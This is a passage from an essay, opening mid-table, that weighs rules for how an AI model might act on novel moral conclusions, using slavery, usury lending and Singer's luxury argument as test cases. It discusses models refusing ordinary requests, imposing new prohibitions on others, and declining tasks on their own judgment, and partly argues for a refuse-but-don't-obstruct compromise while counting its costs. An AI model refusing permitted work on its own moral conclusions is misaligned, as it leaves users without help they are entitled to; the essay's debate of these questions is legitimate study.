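| Raise conclusions for discussion | Argues for abolition with people who profit from slavery | Argues for interest with merchants and theologians |

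Because both conclusions are correct, these cases show the drawbacks of each rule but not how many mistakes it prevents. In the case of the charity's invented child, where the conclusion is wrong, keeping to conventional conduct would prevent the lie, checking new permissions would make the model doubt its reasoning, and discussion would let someone else point out the problem, provided the model waited for an answer.

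Karnofsky himself follows a version of the first rule. He keeps some conventional codes, such as that deceiving people is bad and keeping his word is good, and uses utilitarianism only where it does not challenge them, such as in deciding where to donate. One commenter asked where these codes come from, if not from the system Karnofsky had just defended. Hare could have answered that people who follow firm habits do more good than people who calculate consequences. That answer may suit an AI too, since many of the most dangerous actions a model's reasoning could lead it to take involve deceiving people or breaking commitments.

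A private person in South Carolina who came to think slavery wrong could have kept to conventional conduct and still refused to own slaves, since convention allowed slaveholding but did not require it. He could not have sheltered a runaway. An assistant has less freedom because its work consists of other people's requests. If the planter asks for a bill of sale, the conventional thing is to write it. In Florence the same rule does much less harm, because the merchant only loses some business and a borrower may have to look elsewhere.

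The rule of checking only new permissions handles slavery best. It is meant to guard against mistaken permissions because they can hurt other people, whereas someone who wrongly gives something up often loses only a benefit. But the same conclusion can forbid one person's conduct and permit another's. If slavery is wrong, an owner may not keep a slave, but the slave may run away and a neighbour may help, which slave-owners condemned as theft. The rule would let the assistant refuse to draft a bill of sale for a slave, but it would make the assistant doubt whether it may help someone escape.

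New prohibitions can also do harm, especially if a model imposes them on others. If an assistant in a society that had always lent at interest had concluded that this was a sin, the rule would not have checked that conclusion. A model that accepted Singer's argument about luxuries might refuse to help anyone plan a holiday. The rule is therefore safer if it lets a model decline to take part in something but not stop other people from doing it.

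Discussing a new conclusion with other people provides the second opinion described earlier. If the people who discuss the 116 arguments judge as well as the model and make different mistakes, about 62% of the arguments that survive will be sound. But people can have a strong interest in rejecting a sound argument, as slave-owners did with the argument for abolition. If people accept only 10% of the sound arguments, the same share as of the unsound ones, discussion doesn't improve the mix and the figure stays at 16%. Discussion can also take generations, as it did among the Pennsylvania Quakers over slavery. The debate about charging interest on loans was slow too, but waiting did far less damage. The debate about slavery would probably have gone better if it had included enslaved people, whose interests did not bias them towards keeping it.

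*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about AI alignment, argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. If AI systems come to do much of the world's reasoning and all of them dismiss unpopular conclusions, they could lock in present verdicts without anyone deciding to. But a model that pressed its conclusions on hundreds of millions of users might change their minds through repetition alone. Developers could instead leave the question open by publishing such conclusions with the arguments for them, so that philosophers and the people affected could examine them before the model took a side in ordinary conversations.

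A model could also combine these rules by reporting its new conclusions, declining to take part in what it has come to think seriously wrong, and otherwise keeping to conventional conduct, without deceiving or obstructing anyone. The planter would then have to write his own bill of sale, and the merchant would have to wait. But with the figures used above, about five in six of the arguments behind the model's refusals would be unsound. Someone who can't get a recipe for roast chicken loses little, but a dying patient who can't get information about the law on assisted suicide may lose a great deal.

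OpenAI avoids this drawback by telling the assistant to refuse a request only when its rules require it. Those rules forbid helping with forced labour, so a model that followed them would not write the bill of sale. But OpenAI could write that prohibition only because people had already come to condemn slavery, so it can't use the same approach for a practice that nearly everyone still accepts.
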